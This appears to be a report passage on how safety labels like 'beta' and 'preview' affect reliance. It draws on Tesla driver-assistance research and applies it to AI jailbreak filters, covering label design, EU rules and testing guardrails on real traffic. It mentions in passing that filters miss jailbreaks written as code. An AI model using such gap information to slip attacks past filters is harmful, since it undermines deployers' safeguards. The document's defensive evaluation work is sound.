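People can rely too much on a safeguard because they misunderstood its label, but they can also do so after reading and understanding every warning. The closest evidence comes from driver assistance, where researchers can watch people use a safety-critical system and where Tesla released one to the public as a "beta". These systems are at Level 2 on the car industry's automation scale, which means the car controls its speed and stays in its lane, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A driver who stops watching because the car usually steers well behaves much like a bank that cancels its human review because a filter usually works.

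### What drivers infer from a name

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reports a telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The interviewers gave each driver two names chosen at random from five: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. They didn't mention the car brands or describe the systems, all of which were Level 2. They then asked which activities would be safe while each system was on.

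In the survey described in IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), people were more likely to consider each activity safe when the system was called "Autopilot" than when it had any of the other names. Forty-eight percent of those asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. A separate survey, AAA's *What's In A Name?* (2018), found that 40% of Americans expected that systems with names such as Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist could drive the car by themselves.

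Teoh's random assignment makes it likely that the names caused the difference. But some drivers will have recognised "Autopilot" as Tesla's, so part of the effect may come from what they had heard about Tesla. Few of the drivers had used a Level 2 system, and the survey covers only their understanding and beliefs, not the actions that would link a label to harm.

### One car with two names

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, measured drivers' behaviour on a real road. The 90 participants had never used a Level 2 system. They drove a Cadillac equipped with Super Cruise, with the logos hidden. Before the drive, half of them received training that called the system "AutonoDrive" and emphasised what it could do. The other half received training that called it "DriveAssist" and emphasised its limits and the driver's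 responsibility. Both versions contained the same basic safety information, and neither contained anything false. Each participant spent about 35 minutes on a Maryland highway with a researcher in the passenger seat.

| Measure | "AutonoDrive" | "DriveAssist" |
|---|---|---|
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, soon after first turning the system on | 81% | 61% |
| The same, across all four parts of the drive that the researchers analysed | 88% | 77% |
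| Knew after the drive that the system does not respond to cars at its sides | 44% | 84% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it is | 42% | 11% |

Drivers who took both hands off the wheel showed confidence but were not necessarily misusing the system, because Super Cruise checks where drivers are looking, not whether they are holding the wheel. Slow responses when the system unexpectedly handed back control were a better sign of overreliance. The AutonoDrive group was more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's fact sheet on the experiment (2020). A car going 60 miles an hour travels about 440 feet in five seconds.

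Nearly all the drivers in both groups knew they had to pay attention throughout, so wrong beliefs about their own role can't explain the difference in behaviour, although wrong beliefs about the system might. The training materials stated explicitly that the system could not detect cars at its sides, yet more than half of the AutonoDrive group still got this wrong after driving. Evidently, even an accurate disclaimer that is prominent enough to read can fail to correct the impression created by the rest of the material.

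Singer and Jenness changed the name and the training together, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Each group also had only 45 drivers, and the groups didn't differ on many of the questions, including 16 of the 17 about how to operate the system. The wording seems to have affected how much drivers expected from the system more than whether they learned to use it.

A German driving simulator experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, summarised by Singer and Jenness, measured harm as well as reliance. Participants read an introduction that either promoted or lowered trust in a more automated car, at Level 3, where drivers may look away until the car signals them to take over. Those who read the trust-promoting version looked away from the road more, responded more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash. The crashes were simulated, but this is fairly direct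 evidence that an introduction can change an outcome. However, participants read a whole introduction, while a deployer may see only one word on a settings page.

### Tesla's names before the California authorities

California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of false advertising in November 2023. The department objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a statement that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge agreed that the names were misleading. The judge found that Tesla had used ambiguity intentionally, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

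The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. On 16 December 2025, the California DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before suspending its dealer licence (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing and avoided the suspension (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). It had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

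Tesla then sued to overturn the decision. It argued that the DMV had not shown that consumers were actually confused, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) quotes Tesla's claim in the filing that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that they do not make the car autonomous. Tesla also complained in the filing that the DMV had called no consumers as witnesses and had relied almost entirely on one law professor.

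Singer and Jenness's experiment weakens the part of Tesla's argument about repeated statements, because drivers in that study misunderstood a limitation that their training had spelled out. It can't show that Tesla's customers were misled, because they bought a different system with a different name, and many had far longer to learn about it.

Car buyers have brought a separate case in California over Tesla's claim that its cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let them sue as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court held that the buyers couldn't show that every member had seen the claim. It did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to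 Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. The ruling concerned the first step in the chain, whether people notice the wording at all. Deployers who sued as a group over a guardrail's "production ready" label could also have difficulty showing that every member had seen it.

Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla's European websites replaced "Full Self-Driving" with "Tesla Assisted Driving" in October 2026, while its US site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Germany's transport ministry had called the old name misleading. But Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, found that the new German page was otherwise a translation of the American one. It still claimed that the car could drive "almost anywhere" under supervision and that the system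 was seven times safer than human drivers. Singer and Jenness changed the emphasis of the training along with the name, so changing only the name may have a smaller effect than they found.

### What the word "beta" did

The California DMV objected to names that exaggerated what the cars could do, and Teoh tested only product names, so this evidence doesn't cover the word "beta". Tesla's "Full Self-Driving Beta" (FSD Beta), launched in October 2020, combined an ambitious name with a cautious maturity label. It extended automated driving from highways to city streets, but drivers still had to supervise it constantly.

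For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers between February and June 2022. All used standard Autopilot, and 82% also had FSD Beta. The table shows how many interviewees mentioned each effect.

| Effect that drivers described | Autopilot | FSD Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Less mental or physical work | 73 | None recorded |
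| More mental or physical work | None recorded | 25 |
| Less stress | 33 | None recorded |
| More stress | None recorded | 19 |
| Taking their eyes off the road | 46 | None recorded |
| Relying on the system when tired, distracted or otherwise impaired | 22 | None recorded |
| Driving hands-free beyond what the system allows | 21 | 2 |
| Being better prepared to take over | None recorded | 31 |

Drivers were far more careful with FSD Beta. One estimated giving it "200% attention" and Autopilot 80%. Another compared using it to babysitting.

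The word "beta" was only one of several possible reasons drivers stayed alert. Before they could use the system, Tesla emailed them a warning that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them not to become complacent. One interviewee repeated that phrase almost exactly, so at least some drivers read the warning and remembered it. Drivers also had good reason to believe the warning once they used the system. One counted 43 occasions on an 11-mile round trip when it had to be switched off. With software that unreliable, drivers would probably have been alert whatever Tesla called it.

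The two systems differed in other ways too. Drivers mostly used Autopilot on highways, where less happens, and had used it for 27 months on average, compared with eight for FSD Beta. Tesla had picked many of the FSD Beta drivers for their high safety scores. But Tesla's manuals called Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, a beta feature too, so if drivers became complacent with Autopilot, the word "beta" alone can't have been enough to keep them alert.

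The drivers also reported their own behaviour, and Nordhoff and colleagues recruited them through online Tesla communities, whose members are probably more enthusiastic than most owners. The study therefore shows that a cautious label, a specific warning and frequent visible failures can together keep people vigilant, but not how much each contributed.

The FSD Beta drivers knew within minutes that Tesla's warning was justified. A preview guardrail usually comes with the label and perhaps a general warning, but its failures are usually less visible.

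Tesla has since replaced "Beta" with "Supervised" in the system's name. The new label refers to what drivers have to do rather than to the software's stage of development. The interviews took place before the change, so they can't show whether it led drivers to supervise the car better. A before-and-after comparison would also be difficult because Tesla kept updating the software.

### When people understand the warning and rely anyway

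Some of the Autopilot drivers knew they were breaking the rules. One, who looked away from the road for a couple of minutes, told Nordhoff and colleagues, "I know you shouldn't do that, but I'm doing it in a controlled environment". Others hung weights on the steering wheel to trigger the sensor that checks for hands. These drivers understood the rules but had concluded that the rules were too strict, because they had used Autopilot for a long time without a serious problem.

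In Singer and Jenness's experiment, good experiences also raised drivers' confidence. After 35 minutes on a highway, the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the system could handle heavy snow. In the DriveAssist group, the share who wrongly expected the system to slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. Before the drive, the two groups gave different answers about all eight possible collisions the researchers described. Afterwards they differed on only three, largely because the group with the cautious training became more confident.

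Other research has found that experience corrects people's expectations. Beggiato and Krems, whose work Singer and Jenness also summarise, gave 51 people different descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Some of the descriptions left out its problems. Over three simulated drives in six weeks, everyone's beliefs became more accurate. The people who had read the flattering description steadily lost trust and ended up with the least. The two results may differ because of what happened on the drives, since people can correct a mistaken belief when they see a system fail but have little reason to after an uneventful drive.

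When a guardrail blocks obvious attacks but misses subtle ones, its deployer sees only the blocked attacks, which look like proof that the guardrail works. Even a deployer who understood "preview" correctly at first might come to trust the guardrail too much.

### Unmarked products, familiar warnings and feeling protected

A warning on one product can make the products without a warning look safer. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect, a name from experiments with warnings on false news headlines. The effect on unmarked headlines was small, and not every later experiment found it. The "(preview)" label on some Microsoft features could similarly make the unlabelled ones seem more credible.

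Evidence from Tesla drivers suggests this but doesn't prove it. People who had to watch FSD Beta constantly may have found Autopilot trustworthy by comparison. A better test would check whether drivers who had both systems watched the road less while using Autopilot than drivers who had only Autopilot.

Warnings can also lose their effect because people stop noticing a repeated message, which psychologists call habituation, or because they forget it. In a study by Beggiato and colleagues, 15 people drove the same route ten times over two months with adaptive cruise control. They tended to forget limitations they had learned about in training but never encountered. Forgetting would affect a label in much the same way as habituation. A developer who reads "may miss some attacks" in January and sees no missed attacks by June has had no reminder that the warning matters.

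The drivers who weighted their steering wheels show a different problem, because they noticed the car's reminders and found a way to stop them. A more conspicuous warning would not have helped, and might have given them another reason to get round it.

Risk compensation means taking more risks because one feels protected. Studies of people who wear seat belts and bicycle helmets have produced conflicting results on whether it occurs. Several interviews with Tesla drivers fit the idea. One driver said Autopilot came in handy after "a few too many drinks", and another felt safer using it when tired enough to fear falling asleep. Forty-four of the 103 drivers said they used it on long road trips, and one of them would avoid such a trip without it.

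But 15 interviewees, including some with a history of speeding, said Autopilot had made them less aggressive drivers, and 47 said they were more aware of the traffic around them. A driver who admitted to reading and answering emails with Autopilot on had previously read the Wall Street Journal at the wheel of an ordinary Honda Civic. Researchers who don't know what people did before they had the system can easily blame it for an old habit. Nordhoff and colleagues also cite studies in which people reported doing about as many other things at the wheel with partial automation as without it. Findings are also mixed on whether automation makes people drive more.

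### What accident investigators have found

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cited overreliance as a factor in a fatal crash involving Autopilot, in a 2017 report that Singer and Jenness discuss. Board member Christopher Hart commented separately that drivers may conclude from the name that they needn't pay attention, though he presented this as a concern about drivers in general, not as a finding about that driver. In a later fatal crash, in Florida in March 2019, the NTSB's preliminary investigation found that Autopilot was on and that the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel, according to IIHS.

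These reports provide much stronger evidence of what the drivers did than of why they did it. A driver who died can't explain whether the cause was the name, a year of safe journeys or distraction.

Proving that a guardrail led a deployer to drop another check would be harder still. An investigator would need to know which checks the deployer had before, when it removed them and what reasons its staff gave at the time. The AI incident reports that Gao and colleagues analysed include employers who dismissed staff without human review, but those employers relied too much on an AI system's output, not on a guardrail. The claim that guardrails lead deployers to drop other checks is plausible, but until incident reports cover such decisions, it rests mostly on comparisons with drivers.

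### How a useful filter can increase total harm

Suppose 100 attacks a month reach a bank's chatbot, and each successful one costs the bank $1,000. Without a filter, the bank loses $100,000 a month. A filter that stops 70% of the attacks lets 30 through and reduces the loss to $30,000.

Now suppose the bank feels protected and opens the chatbot to many more people, so the number of attacks rises to 400. The filter still stops 70% of them, but 120 get through, and the bank loses $120,000. It would lose the same amount if attacks stayed at 100 but the bank let the chatbot move money, raising the loss from each successful attack to $4,000.

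If the filter stops a share *r* of attacks, the bank's loss is

loss = number of attacks × (1 − *r*) × cost of each successful attack.

The benefit of a filter that stops a fraction *r* of attacks disappears once exposure (the number of attacks multiplied by the harm from each success) has grown by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *r*). For a filter that stops 70% of attacks, that factor is 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3.

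| Share of attacks the filter stops | Growth in exposure that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 70% | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

A bank that doubled both the number of attacks and the cost of each would quadruple its exposure, which is already past the limit for a 70% filter. Replacing a stronger check with the filter would also raise the bank's loss, even if exposure stayed the same.

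A higher total loss doesn't prove that the bank made a mistake. The bank may serve four times as many customers and earn more than enough to cover the extra $20,000. It has overrelied on the filter if it expanded because it thought the filter stopped nearly every attack. If it had believed that the filter stopped 95% of attacks, it would have expected to lose $20,000 a month after the expansion, but would have lost $120,000.

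The example also assumes that the filter keeps stopping 70% of attacks. A chatbot that can move money will probably attract more skilled attackers, so the true limit could be lower than 3.3. None of the driving studies measured how much automation increased people's exposure, and a bank might well have expanded its chatbot for business reasons even without a filter.

### The harm from too much caution

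A cautious label can cost a deployer as much as a reassuring one. If the bank in the example leaves out a filter that stops 70% of attacks because it is in preview, 70 more attacks succeed every month. Over eight months, about as long as Amazon's automated reasoning checks spent in preview, that would add up to 560 more successful attacks, costing the bank $560,000.

Some Tesla drivers made a similar choice with FSD Beta. One took breaks from it because it needed so much attention, and another concluded that it "made no sense to use". Their choices were probably sensible, since driving manually was easier and a watchful driver was already in control. The bank has no such alternative if nobody else is checking the messages.

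Reassuring descriptions can lead to underuse as well. In Beggiato and Krems's experiment, people who read the flattering description ended up trusting the system less than those who knew about its faults from the start. A developer who expects a "production ready" filter to catch everything may switch it off after the first embarrassing failure, even though it had been stopping most attacks.

A driver who reads "beta" can watch the road more closely, and 31 of the interviewees said they were better prepared to take over with FSD Beta. A deployer can't adjust in the moment like that and has to choose in advance whether to add a second check, limit what the chatbot can do or leave the filter out, and the label "preview" doesn't help it choose.

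Even a weak filter is usually better than none if the deployer changes nothing else. The weaker the filter, the smaller the increase in exposure needed to cancel its benefit. If a filter stops only 10% of attacks, an increase in exposure of just over 11% would leave the bank worse off than before it had the filter.

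## How can a label be made harder to misread?

A remedy helps only if it addresses the mistake the deployer made. Clearer wording won't help a developer who never saw the label. If the developer saw it but took "generally available" to mean "effective", making a warning impossible to miss won't correct the misunderstanding.

| What goes wrong | Remedy | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer doesn't notice the label | A technical gate, such as a feature that stays off until a developer turns it on | Usage data on programming tools |
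| The deployer misunderstands it | Separate labels for separate promises, or a short table of test results | Randomised trials of drug information |
| The deployer can't tell whether to believe it | Test results in a standard format, legal duties, outside certification | Little direct evidence |
| The deployer acts on a true claim that doesn't fit its own traffic | Tests on the deployer's own traffic | Reports from single organisations |

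### Separate labels for separate promises

A provider could replace "preview" with three short entries covering the interface, the support and how well the safeguard protects. UiPath's filter probably combined a new connection with an established Microsoft classifier. For a filter like that, the entries might read "Interface: new, may change without notice", "Support: office hours, no SLA" and "Protection: not measured". Many providers would find the third entry awkward, because it would reveal on the product page that they had never run the tests.

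The evidence that separate entries would help is indirect. The fish oil experiment suggests that readers apply a claim mainly to the subject it names. "Preview" names no subject, so developers can apply it to whatever they have in mind. But many drivers in the "AutonoDrive" group missed a limitation that their training had stated explicitly, so separate entries would probably reduce misreading but not eliminate it.

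### Drug facts boxes and model facts sheets

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin developed the Drug Facts Box, a one-page table that gives a drug's benefits and harms in numbers. According to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review that Woloshin co-wrote, randomised trials found that consumers who received the box understood more and made better-informed choices than those who received standard information. The box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, gives patients information that they could not have learned from the word "approved". It shows that the drug's two main trials, taken together, found no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning, and it gives figures for brain swelling and bleeding.

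It is less clear that the table itself caused the improvement. *Risk communication in tables versus text* points out that one experiment compared fact boxes with official US drug leaflets, which are long, hard to understand and contain different information about benefits and harms, so the box may have done better because of its contents. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* describes a guideline that made no clear recommendation on fact boxes. Its developers found only two small randomised trials, though both were positive. Another randomised study, *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects*, tested two versions of the box and a plain narrative that included numbers. This suggests that providers should be more concerned with publishing the numbers than with how they are laid out.

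Researchers have proposed similar "model facts" sheets for AI used in hospitals. In a trial, researchers give participants the sheet to read, but developers choosing a model have to look for it themselves. Few of the developers Gao and colleagues interviewed described doing so. They recommend that model developers improve their documentation, and that researchers and policymakers write a checklist for developers who build on the models. A checklist could at least prompt these developers to read the sheet.

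A facts sheet could also hurt the first provider to publish one. Deployers might avoid the only filter with a stated weakness, just as the doctors avoided the drug described as unproven. Requiring every provider to fill in the same lines would make the format fairer and more useful.

### Technical gates

A label is harder to overlook if developers must take a step to turn the feature on than if it only appears on a settings page. Rust programmers have to name an unstable feature in their code to use it, and Kubernetes now leaves new beta interfaces off until an administrator enables them. Some AI companies do something similar for services they host. Anthropic, for example, has required developers who want certain beta features to name them in a header, a line of settings sent with each request. Developers who type the header see the word "beta" in it.

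The developer who passes the gate does so for everyone further down the supply chain. If a reseller writes the header into its chatbot platform, the platform sends it automatically, and a bank that buys the platform never sees it. Most of the Rust packages affected by unstable features had inherited them in a similar way. The original provider can't easily warn the bank, because it has no contract with the bank and may not know the bank exists. The reseller could add a second gate by requiring the bank to turn on the preview filter in its own settings.

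Keeping an unfinished feature off by default is also riskier when the feature is a safeguard. A bank that never turns on a filter that stops 70% of attacks lets through attacks it could have blocked, whereas a company that never turns on a beta scheduling tool only loses a convenience. A provider could address this by running a new filter in a monitoring mode that records what it would have blocked. The filter would block nothing until the deployer opted in, and the deployer could use those records to decide whether to do so.

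An expiry date on a beta filter forces the provider to finish or withdraw it, but withdrawal can leave a chatbot unprotected. Putting the date on the test results is safer, because the readiness claim then expires while the filter keeps running.

### Test results that travel with the product

Mozilla.ai publishes benchmark scores alongside its any-guardrail library, which developers use to add guardrails to their applications. Its documentation, *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, explains how the scores also go into a structured file that other programs can read. Each score carries a record of how the testers obtained it:

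- the dataset and its version
- the rule for deciding which items counted as harmful
- the measure, such as F1
- the way the testers set the threshold
- the software that ran the test

Mozilla.ai's software compares two scores only if they were measured the same way. For instance, it separates an F1 score at a threshold of 0.5 from an "optimal" F1 score, which uses whichever threshold worked best on that test. A developer who copied a default threshold might never reach the optimal score. The software shows a missing score as a dash, not a zero, so that readers don't mistake an untested guardrail for a useless one.

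Entries can also carry a warning that the guardrail was trained on the test data. The documentation's sample entry shows a Deepset detector with a score of 0.91 and this warning. In Mozilla.ai's comparison, which used other data, a Deepset detector wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless prompts. A developer who saw only the 0.91 would have had no reason to expect so many false alarms.

A deployer's software could check such a file and block the installation of any filter without a score for the relevant task, which would protect even a developer who reads no documentation. But because the matching is strict, a developer choosing between two guardrails may find no scores that the software will compare. Mozilla.ai also runs its tests separately from the automatic checks on its code, so a new version of a guardrail doesn't automatically get a new score.

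### The EU's rules for unfinished software

Makers of some installed software will soon need more than the word "beta" on an unfinished release. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. A manufacturer may still release unfinished software that falls short of them, but it must display a visible sign that the software does not comply and is available only for testing. The software may be available only for the limited time that testing requires, so a company could hardly keep a non-compliant installed program in beta for five years, as Google did with Gmail. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), informal guidance by its staff, give alpha versions, beta versions and release candidates as examples of unfinished software. The manufacturer should assess the risks before releasing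 a test version and should not force users to upgrade to it.

Most of the Act's obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance the Commission adopted in July. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. Software that reaches the market before December 2027 is exempt from the other requirements unless its maker later modifies it substantially.

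Many guardrails will fall outside the Act because they run on the provider's computers. The Act covers software that customers download or install, and it covers a remote service only if the service is part of such a product and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. Microsoft's hosted Content Safety filter would therefore usually be outside the Act, while the container version that customers run on their own machines is probably covered. The same classifier could then need a warning sign only in its container version.

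Free open-source software is usually outside too, but Orrick notes an exception for software that its maker uses to make money from other products or services. OpenAI's Guardrails library is free, but its jailbreak detector runs by default on a model that OpenAI charges for. A regulator might argue that the library helps sell the model, but could equally see it as a free tool that happens to work with a paid model.

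The sign would show deployers that the software hasn't met the Act's security requirements, which concern matters such as whether attackers can break into it. A filter could probably meet all of them and still miss half of all jailbreaks. Deployers who got used to seeing the sign on unfinished software might also take its absence as evidence of good protection. The Commission's guidance on testing may help more. Manufacturers must keep testing a product throughout its support period, normally at least five years, and must review whether new threats require new tests rather than simply repeating the old ones.

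### The EU's rules on declared accuracy

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring the information a deployer needs, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, from the official online text of the Act, the instructions for such a system must include:

- its intended purpose
- the accuracy that the provider has tested and that users can expect, with the measures used
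- any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy
- its expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs

Article 15 repeats the duty to declare accuracy, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. Article 14 requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output.

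A declared figure is useful only if it is based on a suitable measure. If 100 of a bank's 100,000 monthly conversations are attacks, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. The Act requires "relevant" measures, which should rule out that kind of figure, but the standards meant to settle such details are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and are still working on the others.

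Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as judging creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

A jailbreak filter on a chatbot that answers questions about bank accounts is probably not high-risk, so its provider would have no duty under these articles to declare how accurate it is. A law that the European Union passed in July 2026 defines "safety component" to include any component meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, which fits many guardrails. But such a component makes an AI system high-risk only in a product that falls under certain EU safety laws and that an outside body has to assess. A filter in a medical device might qualify.

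The requirements change if the bank adds the filter to an AI system that decides who gets a loan. The system's "provider" under the Act, which could be the bank if it built the system, must then have a written agreement with the filter's supplier that specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The label "preview" alone would be unlikely to meet that requirement. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

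### A UL mark for AI products

In October 2025, UL Solutions, a US company known for certifying the safety of electrical goods, published UL 3115, a set of criteria for AI products. UL Solutions says products that meet the criteria may earn the UL Mark. Gao and colleagues note that the criteria also cover purely digital products, such as customer service applications built on language models, so the bank's chatbot could be eligible, and perhaps the filter too. Panel Builder US's *UL Solutions Issues First Certifications Under AI Safety Testing Service* reported that the first certificates went instead to products that manage energy, power, cooling and operations.

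In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), chief scientist Robert Slone said UL was delivering these services "entirely through document review". A reviewer can use the documents a customer submits to check that the customer ran sensible tests and kept proper records, but won't discover a jailbreak the customer never tried. TRUSTe's privacy seal had a similar weakness, but UL may do much better, since it checks against published criteria and plans to recertify products as they change.

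Slone said that a certificate covers one version and one use at one point in time, and that UL does not declare AI "safe" in a broad sense. These limits do not fit on a mark, so a deployer would have to read the certificate to find out whether it covered the filter, the chatbot or only one way of using them.

### Rewriting a "preview" label

Suppose a provider has marked a jailbreak filter "Preview" and nothing else. It could add five lines (the filter and its figures are invented):

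| Line | Statement |
|---|---|
| Tested use | Version 1.3 at a threshold of 0.7, on English customer service chats of up to five turns |
| Recall | Caught 540 of 600 known jailbreaks (90%) |
| False positives | Flagged 60 of 2,000 harmless chats (3%) |
| Known gaps | Caught only 12 of 40 jailbreaks written as computer code. Not tested on other languages or on attacks hidden in documents |
| Expiry | Tested on 1 November 2026. Results lapse on 1 May 2027, or earlier if the provider changes the filter |

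The table gives counts as well as percentages, so a reader can see that the figure for computer code is based on only 40 attacks. It leaves out precision because that depends on the base rate, which differs for every deployer. A bank can estimate its false alarms by multiplying its own traffic by the false positive rate.

The bank can also use these lines to make decisions that it couldn't make with "Preview". If its chatbot only answers questions in English, the filter looks useful, as long as someone can deal with the false alarms. If the chatbot reads documents that customers upload, the fourth line shows that the provider has no results for that use. The bank would then have to test the filter on attacks in such documents itself or add another check.

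Many developers won't read five lines in place of a one-word label. The provider could put a short version on the settings page, such as "catches 90% of known jailbreaks in English chats", and link to the rest. But then people will quote the 90% without mentioning the gaps, as they can quote an AILuminate grade without the reference system's failure rate.

The numbers will also go out of date as attackers change their methods. An old "90%" could mislead a deployer more than "preview" does, because it looks exact. Six months is an arbitrary limit, and a shorter one would make the provider pay for more testing or leave the filter with a lapsed statement for much of the year. Attackers can read the fourth line too, so a provider might name a broad weakness without publishing examples. Some companies will hesitate to make precise claims for legal reasons, because the FTC's cases against Evolv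 and IntelliVision suggest that such claims are easier to disprove.

### Testing on the deployer's own traffic

Even a perfect label describes only the provider's tests, so it can't establish how well a safeguard will work for a deployer's customers. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (Clark, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes how Oak National Academy, a public body that supplies lesson materials to teachers in England, tested its safeguards on its own material when it built Aila, an AI assistant for planning lessons. Aila ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had its own moderation, but Oak did not think that was enough for pupils as young as five. It wrote detailed safety instructions for the model, screened what users typed, and built a separate AI moderator to check each section of a lesson. It also expected teachers to review every lesson before using it.

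Before the launch in September 2024, Oak ran the moderator on lessons its experts had already checked for sensitive content, and adjusted it until its judgements matched the experts'. Afterwards, Oak tested the moderator on 45,000 lessons users had created and more than 1,000 that Aila had written without a user.

The lessons generated without users were too mild, because Aila stays close to the national curriculum when nobody steers it, while real teachers sometimes pushed it towards less suitable content. A bank that tested a filter only on chats written by a language model could be misled in the same way.

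Oak also got misleading test results when it gave the moderator complete lessons. In real use, the moderator checks a lesson as Aila writes it, so it might block one called "weapons of mass destruction" because of the title. The finished lesson might turn out to be a suitable religious studies class on the ethics of such weapons, and the moderator might then only advise the teacher to take care. Oak fixed the test by feeding in lessons piece by piece, as the live system does.

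A bank could adapt Oak's approach in five checks:

1. Run the filter on about 2,000 real conversations, with personal details removed if the provider's terms require it, and have staff judge the flagged ones. If about 3% are false alarms, a sample of that size gives the rate to within roughly one percentage point.
2. Use the same version, threshold and sequence of messages as the live chatbot.
3. Send known attacks through a test copy of the chatbot. If the filter catches 270 out of 300, its recall on attacks of that kind is probably between 86% and 93%.
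4. Read some of the conversations that the filter passed, starting with those that scored just below the threshold. Oak's experts reviewed lessons that the moderator had rated safe as well as those it had flagged.
5. Repeat the tests when the provider changes the filter or customers start using the chatbot differently. Oak found weak spots in lessons on events after the model's training, such as the 2024 US election.

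The planted attacks are necessary because attacks that the filter misses are rare in ordinary traffic. If 100 of the bank's 100,000 conversations are attacks and the filter catches 90, the other ten are among about 97,000 conversations that it passed. Staff who read 1,000 of those at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding at least one.

Even with these results, the bank still has to decide how many false alarms it will accept. Oak deliberately made its moderator oversensitive, accepting that it would block some good lessons. The moderator scores each kind of harmful content from 1 to 5, where 5 means no concern, and any lower score in a "toxic" category blocks the lesson. A bank whose chatbot only gives out opening hours could reasonably choose a less sensitive moderator. Clark and colleagues report no error rates, so other organisations can copy Oak's methods but can't tell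 how well its moderator works.

Oak published its code and its set of illustrative lessons so that other education companies could test their own filters. Banks could pool their test attacks in a similar way.
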